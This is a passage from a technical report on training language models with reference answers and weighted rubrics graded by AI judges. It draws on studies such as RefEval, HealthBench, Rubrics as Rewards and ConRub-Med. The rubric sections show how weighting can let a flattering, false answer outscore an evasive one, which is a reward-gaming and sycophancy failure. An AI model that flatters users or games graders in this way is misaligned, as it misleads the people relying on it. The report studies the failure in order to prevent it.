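The main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as "effective and factually correct" and instructs the judge to check the candidates' facts against it, work out how it meets the request, and mark down anything that goes beyond the reference. With the alternative prompt, RefMatch, the judge chooses the candidate more similar to the reference. Shared wording does not count as a match if the candidate does not follow the instruction.

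Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 11 openly available models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. Two datasets contain general instructions, and one of these is designed to trick the judge with worse answers that have an engaging tone or good formatting but do not follow the instruction. The others cover conversations of several turns, summaries written to particular specifications, and tasks such as classification and rewriting. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11 judges, wrote the references. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it chose the same answer as the human annotators. The team ran every comparison in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position.

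| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | No reference | 72.3% |
| The team's own prompt without a reference | No reference | 73.7% |
| Reference added with little guidance | The judge itself | 73.3% |
| Reference added with little guidance | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

RefEval gains 6.8 percentage points over the basic prompt, but some of that comes from better general instructions. The team's own reference-free prompt uses much of the same wording and reaches 73.7%, so the reference and the directions for using it account for about 5.4 points. The directions matter a great deal, since a reference from GPT-4o was only 0.7 points better than one the judge wrote for itself when the judge had little guidance.

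The largest improvement over the basic prompt was on the dataset of tricks, from 61.7% to 74.9%. This is encouraging for contested science, since Hosking and colleagues found that human raters overlook errors in assertive texts, and a judge with a reference can check the answer against it instead of relying on tone. However, the worse answers in that dataset fail to follow instructions, and such failures may be easier to spot than a false claim about vaccines.

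Weaker judges gained the most from references. Meta's small Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o scored 87.6% with references it had written itself, compared with 86.9% under the basic prompt. References seem to help mainly by supplying information the judge lacks.

To see whether better references could help strong judges too, one author rewrote 23 references in the dataset of tricks without seeing the candidate answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The test somewhat favored GPT-4o, because the team had picked 23 cases that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, so changing those references could hardly lower its score. Three other judges also gained 1.8 to 1.9 points.

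References also raised agreement among the judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of comparisons. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is with human raters.

### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They took 60,000 instructions from a public dataset and had DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, write a reference answer to each.

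In the first stage, each small model was trained to imitate the references. In the second, it generated five answers to every instruction and compared all ten possible pairs, using the reference as a guide, for a total of 600,000 comparisons. The best and worst of the five answers formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training without a separate reward model.

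DPO relies on the formula for the ideal trained model given earlier. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = (1/β) × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers therefore imply a reward for each answer. DPO inserts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry equation, where the constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt. It then adjusts the model so that the equation gives the judge's chosen answers a higher probability of being preferred. If the judge consistently prefers a false answer, DPO will push the model toward it, just as training with a reward model that had the same preference would.

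Two public tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured the result. In both, a strong AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, and a higher score means the judge picks the model's answers more often.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
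| Imitation, then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then judging with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from imitation, and a model improves a good deal further when it judges its own answers without a reference. Giving the judge the reference adds another 5.6 and 4.9 points for Llama and 4.9 and 2.3 points for Qwen. The 2.3-point gain is about as large as the margin of error on each of the two scores compared. RefEval also did about as well as a reward model other researchers had trained on preference data (73.9 and 58.6 for Llama, 66.8 and 72.2 for Qwen).

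Scoring answers by how many words they shared with the reference, a method called ROUGE, worked less well, bringing Llama to 56.4 and 52.1. Counting shared words is a poor check on meaning because two answers can express the same fact in different words, and adding "not" can make a true sentence false.

The team repeated the Llama training with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. Imitating these references gave a score of only 28.7 on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.9 for the DeepSeek-V3 references. Judging with the GPT-4o-mini references still beat judging without them, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. A reference can therefore help a judge even when it is not a very good answer to imitate. But in both cases, every training prompt needs its own reference, and the model has to generalise from those prompts to whatever users ask later.

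### What the accuracy figures measure

Nearly all the references in these experiments came from stronger language models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 60,000 for about $40. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to produce each of their own finance questions. At that pace, 60,000 questions would take about 30 years of full-time work. Contested science has far fewer central claims, so experts could write references for them, but users can ask about each claim in many ways. A developer who used a stronger model to write the references would correct only the mistakes that the stronger model does not make.

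The accuracy figures also depend on the annotators' choices being correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may be an unreliable standard and that judges tuned on them inherit their biases. On contested science, this could penalize a judge for being right. If most annotators preferred an answer that blames vaccines for autism, the dataset would list it as the better answer, and a judge that correctly followed the reference would score lower. Shi's datasets mostly avoid this problem because their tasks are less controversial and the annotators largely agreed. But the team left out one dataset's open-ended questions, partly because such categories are more subjective, and those questions are probably the closest to what people ask a chatbot about vaccines or climate.

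The training results have a similar limitation, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard record which answer an AI judge prefers. References helped both models most clearly on coding and mathematics. Shi and colleagues did not separately test whether either model made fewer false claims about science.

### Correct, weak and wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues measured correctness more directly, using questions with definite answers. They wrote 160 questions in business and finance with the help of experts and took 40 on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. GPT-4 had written the MT-Bench reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, found an area of zero instead of 3, and concluded that the three points lay on a line.

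After correcting these references, the team had five models judge answers with no reference, with a reference that the judge wrote itself, or with the human-checked one. They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when a judge agrees no more than chance would produce and 1 when it always agrees. GPT-4o's results for choosing the correct answer from a pair depended on whether it could answer the question itself:

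| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own reference | Human-checked reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Letting GPT-4o write its own reference improved the overall figure, but only because it could answer most of the questions correctly. On the questions it got wrong, it judged worse with its own reference than with none. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this. Similarly, a judge that does well on science in general could still write a popular misconception into its reference and then give higher ratings to answers that repeat it.

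Human-checked references also helped weaker judges outperform stronger ones in some conditions. When grading single answers, Qwen2.5-7B with these references reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52. On pairs, however, Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64. Agreement with the analysts may slightly overstate the benefit of the human-checked references, because the analysts had read the same references before grading.

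The researchers then edited the human references to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the kappa was 0.69 with the correct human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. An irrelevant reference taken from a different question gave 0.50. A plausible but mistaken reference was much worse than an irrelevant one, mostly because it led judges to reject correct answers. In a few cases a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference, but this did not happen for most of the correct answers that the wrong references contradicted.

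It made little difference who wrote a correct reference. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the right ones, judges using those answers as references reached 0.61, which is not significantly different from 0.69. A developer could therefore have a model draft references and pay experts to check them, which should take less time than writing them. But Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge that uses its own answers as references may favour its own work more strongly.

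### How a wrong reference passes into the model

RefEval's prompt states that the reference is factually correct, which implies that any candidate answer contradicting it is wrong. Developers usually want this, because the reference is meant to replace the judge's own view of the facts. But the instruction also makes a judge less likely to reject a mistaken reference, even when it could have recognized the error. A prompt that invited judges to question the reference would protect against some of these errors, but it would also let a judge reject a correct reference because of a popular misconception.

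In the worked example, 20% of a model's answers endorse a false belief and β is 5. Suppose an AI judge picks the answer that agrees with the reference in 90% of comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. Those are odds of 9 to 1, so training multiplies the model's odds of giving that kind of answer by 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049. Endorsing answers practically disappear if the reference is correct, but their share rises above 99.9% if it is wrong. Training on human raters who split 60–40 in favour of the false belief raised that share to about 65%.

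Sound knowledge in the starting model gives little protection against a wrong reference. Under the worked example's simplifying assumptions, a model that endorses the false belief in 1% of its answers before training would endorse it in 99.8% afterwards. The quality of the reference is therefore very important when the judge is consistent.

Average accuracy can hide this danger. If a fraction e of references is wrong, the expected kappa is roughly

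(1 − e) × 0.69 + e × 0.21

using the results for questions that GPT-4o could answer. This stays above 0.46, the figure without references, until nearly half of the references are wrong. By that measure a developer should use even a rather unreliable set. But the benefit and the harm fall on different questions. If the reference on vaccines and autism is wrong, the judge will reward the mistake in nearly every comparison on that topic, however good the other references are.

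### How often experts get the answer key wrong

None of these studies counted errors in reference answers about popular misbeliefs, but two difficult AI tests do provide error rates for expert-written questions and answers.

FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, began an AI-assisted review in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that human checks would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12 others, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That left 338 problems, so 42% of the original 350 had contained errors. The rate was slightly lower among the 50 hardest problems, at 38%. These figures count errors of any kind, so the share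 of problems with a wrong final answer may be lower.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Models had probably been losing points for correct answers, the same harm that Krumdick's wrong references caused. Training with the faulty answer key would have taught models to avoid those correct answers.

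The other test is *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), a large collection of expert-level questions from contributors in many fields. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions using a literature-search program and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the 321 answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. The difference between the estimates suggests that experts do not always agree on when an answer counts as wrong.

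In the original review, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers also wanted questions that the leading models of the time could not answer, and Ríos links the high error rate to this selection rule. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models fail all of these but only 10% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty questions and 95 sound ones pass the filter, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34% through selection alone.

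Both audits used AI to find likely errors and people to check them. This lets experts concentrate on doubtful items, but it can miss errors that the AI shares with the author of the answer key. Krumdick's team checked each of its finance references at least twice before using it. For a reference on contested science, a second specialist could work from systematic reviews before seeing the proposed answer, which would make them less likely to approve someone else's mistake.

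### References on contested science

The error rates from these tests do not apply directly to contested science. The tests use questions deliberately written to be at the edge of what experts and machines could answer, and often only a few people had checked a solution. Someone writing a reference answer on one of the main questions in contested science can consult assessments that many specialists have reviewed. The central claim in a reference answer on whether vaccines cause autism should therefore be much less likely to be wrong than an answer about an obscure chemical reaction.

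However, reference answers on contested science would be more likely to share errors. A mistake in one mathematics problem usually affects only that problem, but if a developer bases hundreds of vaccine references on one official website, a change to that site can alter all of them. Experts have also occasionally agreed on something that proved wrong, and checking each reference against the same source would not reveal such an error.

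A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In RefEval, the judge is instructed to discourage material that the reference does not contain. Suppose the reference states that large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but omits that the vaccine can in rare cases cause a severe allergic reaction. An answer that adds this true and useful fact could then lose to one that leaves it out. The reference for an arithmetic problem contains everything the judge needs, but a question about vaccine safety may have many good answers. The judge then has to know which parts of the reference are essential, and a rubric can state this explicitly.

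### The missing comparison

None of the Sun, Krumdick and Shi studies compared reference-guided with ordinary preference training on common misconceptions. The closest work that Krumdick and colleagues cite is a study by Badshah and Sajjad, which tested AI judges on 300 short questions, some from TruthfulQA, a set built around common falsehoods. Some judges agreed closely with human graders, but the study does not show what a model would learn from the AI judges' decisions.

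A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same prompts about vaccines, climate and genetically modified food. One copy would learn from ordinary raters, another from an AI judge without references, and a third from the same judge with expert-checked references. Specialists who did not know which copy wrote each answer would then grade answers to new questions, including some where the user states a false belief. A fourth copy, trained with a few deliberately wrong references and never released, would show how much of the judge's error the model learns and whether the error spreads to related questions.

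## Turning reference answers into weighted rubrics

A rubric can separate the facts an answer about vaccine safety must contain from those that are merely useful. With a single reference answer, the judge has to decide which are which. Most of the evidence on rubrics comes from general medicine, where OpenAI has published a large set written by physicians.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese test. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether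 the answer follows instructions. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 general ones apply to many.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. Criteria that describe something good carry positive points, and criteria that describe a fault carry negative ones. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

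score = points of all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a conversation has two desirable criteria, worth 7 and 5 points, and one fault worth −8. An answer that meets the 7-point criterion but also has the fault scores (7 − 8)/12, or about −0.08. The overall score is the average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

Under this scheme, strengths in one part of an answer can make up for a fault in another. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But an answer with one serious falsehood could still pass, because a minimum count doesn't require it to meet any particular criterion.

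### How often the physicians agreed

To check its GPT-4.1 judge, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against the 34 general criteria, usually with two physicians grading each answer on a given criterion. It reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians within the same range. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts, which came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 answer-criterion pairs.

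OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for the judge. The F1 score for "met" is high when most of the judge's "met" verdicts match the physicians' and the judge finds most of the cases that physicians marked "met". Macro F1 averages this with the F1 score for "not met", so a judge cannot do well by marking everything "met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical search summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

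Physicians agreed with each other in 77.5% of cases, a modest improvement on chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

Borgohain and Mariathas found that how lenient a physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion 15.8%, leaving about 82% that depended on the particular case. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but accounted for only about 3% of its variation, so clearer questions would help only a little.

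The verdicts on factual accuracy matter most for contested science. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI relies too much on human opinion, list the results for 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| Physicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1: no errors | GPT-4.1: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no errors | 3,175 | 221 |
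| Physicians disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both found errors | 246 | 205 |

The physicians disagreed on a quarter of these answers. Both found an error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of those, or 55%. The judge can thus agree with physicians about as often as they agree with one another and still miss more than half of the errors that both physicians find.

Kaul and Khurshid add that agreement is weak evidence of who is right. GPT-4.1 and both physicians reached the same verdict in 66% of the cases. Even if all those shared verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the other cases. HealthBench contains no independent record of which verdicts are correct.

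These were general health questions, and the criterion did not specify which errors the judge should look for. A rubric on a common misconception can state the false claim, so a judge that would otherwise miss a mistake about vaccines and autism may still detect it in an answer.

### Physicians' opinions and graded evidence

A criterion may also be wrong or idiosyncratic because the physician who wrote it relied on personal opinion. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that HealthBench could turn regional habits and individual quirks into standards. They are especially concerned about low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines there may differ and HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival test, criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria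 to the strength of the medical evidence and not explaining why some criteria carry more weight than others.

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying rewards to specific versions of clinical guidelines that include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings, a standard measure of how certain evidence is. Better-supported criteria would count for more, and local circumstances could override a general rule. They report no training results, but *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows that people can write rubrics this way. Clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals linked every criterion that states a medical claim to at least one source, and separate verifiers checked the evidence. They also matched the wording to the certainty of the evidence, so a criterion might require "suggestive of" where "diagnostic of" would be too strong.

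Criteria written by physicians may already depend on published evidence more than these objections imply. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations started by medical professionals. They found that a guideline or similar document directly supported about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions. They don't consider this enough, because guidelines are slow to change and fit unusual patients badly. That objection is weaker for most contested science. Whether vaccines cause autism, for example, is a question about whole populations, and reviews of many large studies answer it better than one physician's experience. A developer who recorded the source of each criterion would also know which ones to re-examine if an official body changed its position.

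A correct criterion can still measure the wrong thing if it is poorly worded. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied HealthBench Professional criteria that combine several requirements. Some give full points to an answer that does "at least one of" several things, and others give none unless it does "all of" them. The researchers split each combined criterion into equal parts and regraded the same answers. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 percentage points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by about 19. The ranking of six models did not change. Physicians may have intended the original scoring, so the shifts do not show that it was wrong.

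In the same study, five AI models also looked for flaws in the criteria. By majority vote, 21% of the criteria required checking a fact without giving the judge enough information to do so, and 89% of conversations lacked a criterion for something the user had requested. These figures are rough because the five models agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty. A developer who trains on such a rubric should still take them seriously, because a missing criterion, which makes a test score inaccurate, also means that a model in training gets no reward for that part of the answer.

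### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used rubrics for training. They took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. GPT-4o wrote an average of 7.5, mostly staying near the minimum.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric marks the dose as essential, an explanation of why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first as important, and an interpretation of one of the laboratory values as optional. It also lists failing to mention the danger of correcting too quickly as a pitfall. A wrong dose in the reference answer would carry over into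 the rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues assigned weights of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to pitfalls. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then checked each criterion separately, and a weighted sum gave the reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with 15 criteria does not count for more than one with 7.

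For this formula, the team worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The wording has to match the sign of the weight. GPT-4o's instructions produced pitfalls such as "Does not mention the risks", which had negative weights. With a weight of +0.9, the same wording would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

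The team also tried a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This avoids hand-picked weights and did best overall, but nobody can tell from the score how much a particular falsehood lowered it.

For each question, the model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers, the judge scored them, and a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compared each score with the others:

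advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The team repeated this for 300 updates. No human compared answers, and the team used no reward model trained on human choices. A popular misbelief could therefore enter training only through the reference answers, the model that wrote the rubrics, or the judge.

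In relative terms, the model trained with the overall-score method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the judge's unaided scores, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Using the same four general criteria for every question, including that the answer contains no factual errors, worked less well than writing a rubric for each question.

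### What the comparisons isolate

Another experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Physicians had already written rubrics for these prompts, so the team could compare the physicians' rubrics with generated ones. All three kinds of rubric in this table used the overall-score method.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
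| Judge's score with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated from a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points. Nothing else about the training changed, so this is the clearest evidence in the table that reference information helps. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Some of that second gain may come from the stronger model that wrote the rubrics, since it could include facts that were not in the reference.

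The rubrics generated without references support that suspicion. They contained no expert information, yet they improved on unguided scoring by 8.1 points. Breaking the task into explicit criteria evidently helps a weak judge, as does using a stronger model's knowledge. When the same kind of generator could see the reference, the score rose from 32.0% to 35.9%, so using the reference to write the rubric added 3.9 points.

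Imitating the expert answers produced the worst results, although those answers contained information that the unguided judge lacked. The comparison changes both the training method and the information, so it cannot show that expert answers are uninformative. Imitation had helped a good deal in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

The smaller gaps in the table may not mean anything. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubrics significantly outperform reference-based scoring, but the difference is 0.3 points and the table has no margins of error. Rubrics that the model o3-mini generated from references score 35.9% in the table but 37.2% elsewhere in the paper, under what appear to be the same conditions. If results can vary by 1.3 points without any deliberate change, the 1.1-point lead of generated rubrics over physicians' rubrics is also best treated as a tie.

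The team then removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and the team suspects this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer is likely to contain. Pitfalls may be easier to write for contested science, because pollsters and fact-checkers have already recorded the popular mistakes and a rubric writer can list them.

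None of these comparisons involved raters who held false beliefs, and the unguided baseline of 23.9% comes from GPT-4o-mini's own scores. The table therefore does not show how well a rubric would counter the influence of raters' false beliefs. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably favours models trained with rubrics.

### A rubric for genetically modified food

Suppose a user asks, "Are genetically modified foods unsafe to eat?" and adds that she has always felt they must be. Agreeing with her would conflict with accuracy. The illustrative rubric below shows how the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* affect the score in such a case.

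The accurate answer is brusque. The evasive answer offers her sympathy, says that people disagree, and calls the matter a personal choice. The flattering answer praises her instincts and tells her that these foods cause cancer, then adds true details about regulation and farming.

| Criterion | Weight | Accurate | Evasive | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as comparable conventional foods | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
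| Avoids claiming that they cause cancer or other diseases | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains that regulators assess new products individually, since a change could introduce an allergen | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separates food safety from other concerns, such as herbicide use | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the user's concern politely | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.38** | **0.41** |

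The weights add up to 3.2. The accurate answer earns 2.6, so its reward is 2.6/3.2, or 0.81. The flattering answer makes a false claim but still scores slightly more than the evasive one, because its true details are worth more than the 0.9 the evasive answer earns by avoiding that claim.

If these were the only three answers in a GRPO group, their advantages would be about 1.15, −0.64 and −0.51, and training would favour the accurate answer. But an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If every answer were either evasive or flattering, the flattering ones would score above average, and training would make them more likely. A model that never gives the correct answer therefore cannot learn it from this rubric.

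Changing the weights changes which answer wins:

| Weights | Accurate | Evasive | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| All criteria equal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Politeness raised to 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Avoiding the false claim raised to 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

If every criterion has equal weight, the flattering answer ties with the accurate one. The flattering answer wins if politeness is worth more than 1.6 and the other weights stay as they are in the rubric. No sensible author would give a single politeness criterion that much weight, but the same thing can happen by accident if a rubric contains six separate criteria for warmth, encouragement and tone, each worth 0.3, because together they are worth 1.8.

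Raising the weight on the false claim puts the flattering answer last, as intended, but it also brings the evasive answer's score closer to that of the accurate answer, because an evasive answer makes no false claims. The essential criterion needs enough weight that a direct answer scores higher than an evasive one. A developer could also set the reward to zero for any answer that makes the false claim.

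Under GRPO, deducting 0.9 for making the false claim has the same effect as awarding 0.9 for avoiding it, as long as the criterion's wording matches the sign of its weight. Switching from the award to the deduction lowers every answer's total by 0.9 and rescales all the rewards equally, and comparing answers within the group cancels both changes. The size of the weight still affects how the answers compare.

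An answer can be both accurate and polite. If the accurate answer also acknowledged the user's concern, its reward would rise from 0.81 to 0.91. A small weight for tone encourages politeness without letting it make up for a falsehood.

### Health-SCORE: reusing physicians' criteria

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the health company Optum reused criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench, covering tasks such as summarising medical records and interpreting laboratory results. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts corrected the groups, producing 29 general criteria. For instance, one criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing laboratory results became part of a general rule against unsupported claims.

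For each new prompt, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is and keeps the most relevant. An AI judge then adds a point for every desirable criterion an answer meets and subtracts one for every fault, and the average is the reward. Selecting criteria made a large difference for a small model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.35 on the HealthBench record-handling tasks with only the relevant criteria in its prompt and 0.05 with all 29.

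Yang and colleagues tested the trained models against physicians' original rubrics, using conversations held out of training. Training with Health-SCORE worked better than training with broad general criteria or with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and it nearly matched training with the physicians' own rubrics. It also gave the best results on a separate Chinese medical test. For general medical tasks, then, a short list of criteria distilled from expert work can replace much of the original list.

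The saving is less useful for contested science because generalising a criterion removes its facts. A physician might write that an answer must say the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. The general version would say only that answers must not make unsupported claims, leaving the judge to identify the claim that the vaccine causes autism as unsupported. Health-SCORE also gives all selected criteria equal weight, which let the flattering answer tie in the food example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria lack weights and may carry over biases from the physicians' originals.

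### ConRub-Med: keeping what three models agree on

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept detailed rubrics for each prompt but had models write them. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for each medical question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, discarded those it classified as wrong, grouped the rest by meaning, and kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it. Each rubric ended up with at most ten of these criteria plus two general ones, for factual correctness and appropriateness. The team built rubrics for 5,166 prompts and used them to train a small model, Qwen3-4B.

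For each criterion, the judge in this method gives 1 point if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the answer leaves it out, and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. A yes-or-no check scores an omission and a falsehood the same, so in the food example the evasive and flattering answers both earned nothing on the essential criterion. Under this method, the evasive answer would still earn 0, but the flattering one would lose a point. The rubric writer does not have to predict the false claim, but the judge has to recognise it as false.

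The team added these features one at a time and tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of HealthBench's most difficult conversations:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.3 |
| Rubrics from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Rubrics that all three models support | 32.7 |
| Same rubrics, with a deduction for wrong content | 36.4 |
| Same, with a second judge to break ties | 39.0 |

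The tie-breaking judge compares answers in pairs when all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, because equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Training also lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions, from 87 to 45 with the agreed rubrics and to 75 with the full method.

Two medical experts compared the agreed criteria with a single model's criteria on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Both rated 99% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, against 86% or 87% of the others. The agreement rule therefore seems to remove irrelevant criteria. Nearly all the criteria in both groups were medically valid, so the study could not show whether the rule also removes false ones.

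### How three models can share one error

Agreement among three models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each model would write a particular kind of false criterion for 10% of questions. If the errors were independent, all three models would make the same one for only 0.1% of questions (0.1³). But if half of each model's errors came from a weakness all three shared, they would all make the error for about 5% of questions, 50 times as many. Adding a fourth or fifth model with the same weakness would hardly reduce that figure.

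Language models learn from much of the same public text, including the same popular claims and official websites, and developers often train one model on another's output. Zhu and colleagues accept that their three generators may share an error. Resnick and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers who all read the same links might also share errors.

ConRub-Med also gives all three models the same reference answer, where one is available, before they write their criteria, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then removes criteria that conflict with it. If the reference contained a mistake about vaccines, all three models could copy it, and their unanimous agreement would come from a single faulty document. If one model instead noticed the mistake, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could delete its correction.

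Requiring unanimity can also remove true information. If each of three models independently has a 60% chance of mentioning a rare side effect, all three will mention it only about 22% of the time. The most widely repeated points are the most likely to be kept, and on contested science some of these may be misconceptions.

As with reference answers, a specialist working from systematic reviews could provide an independent check, and would need to review only the criteria that state facts. Four of the five criteria in the food rubric do, but the checked statements could be reused for hundreds of differently worded questions about genetically modified food.

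## When rubric scores rise and accuracy falls

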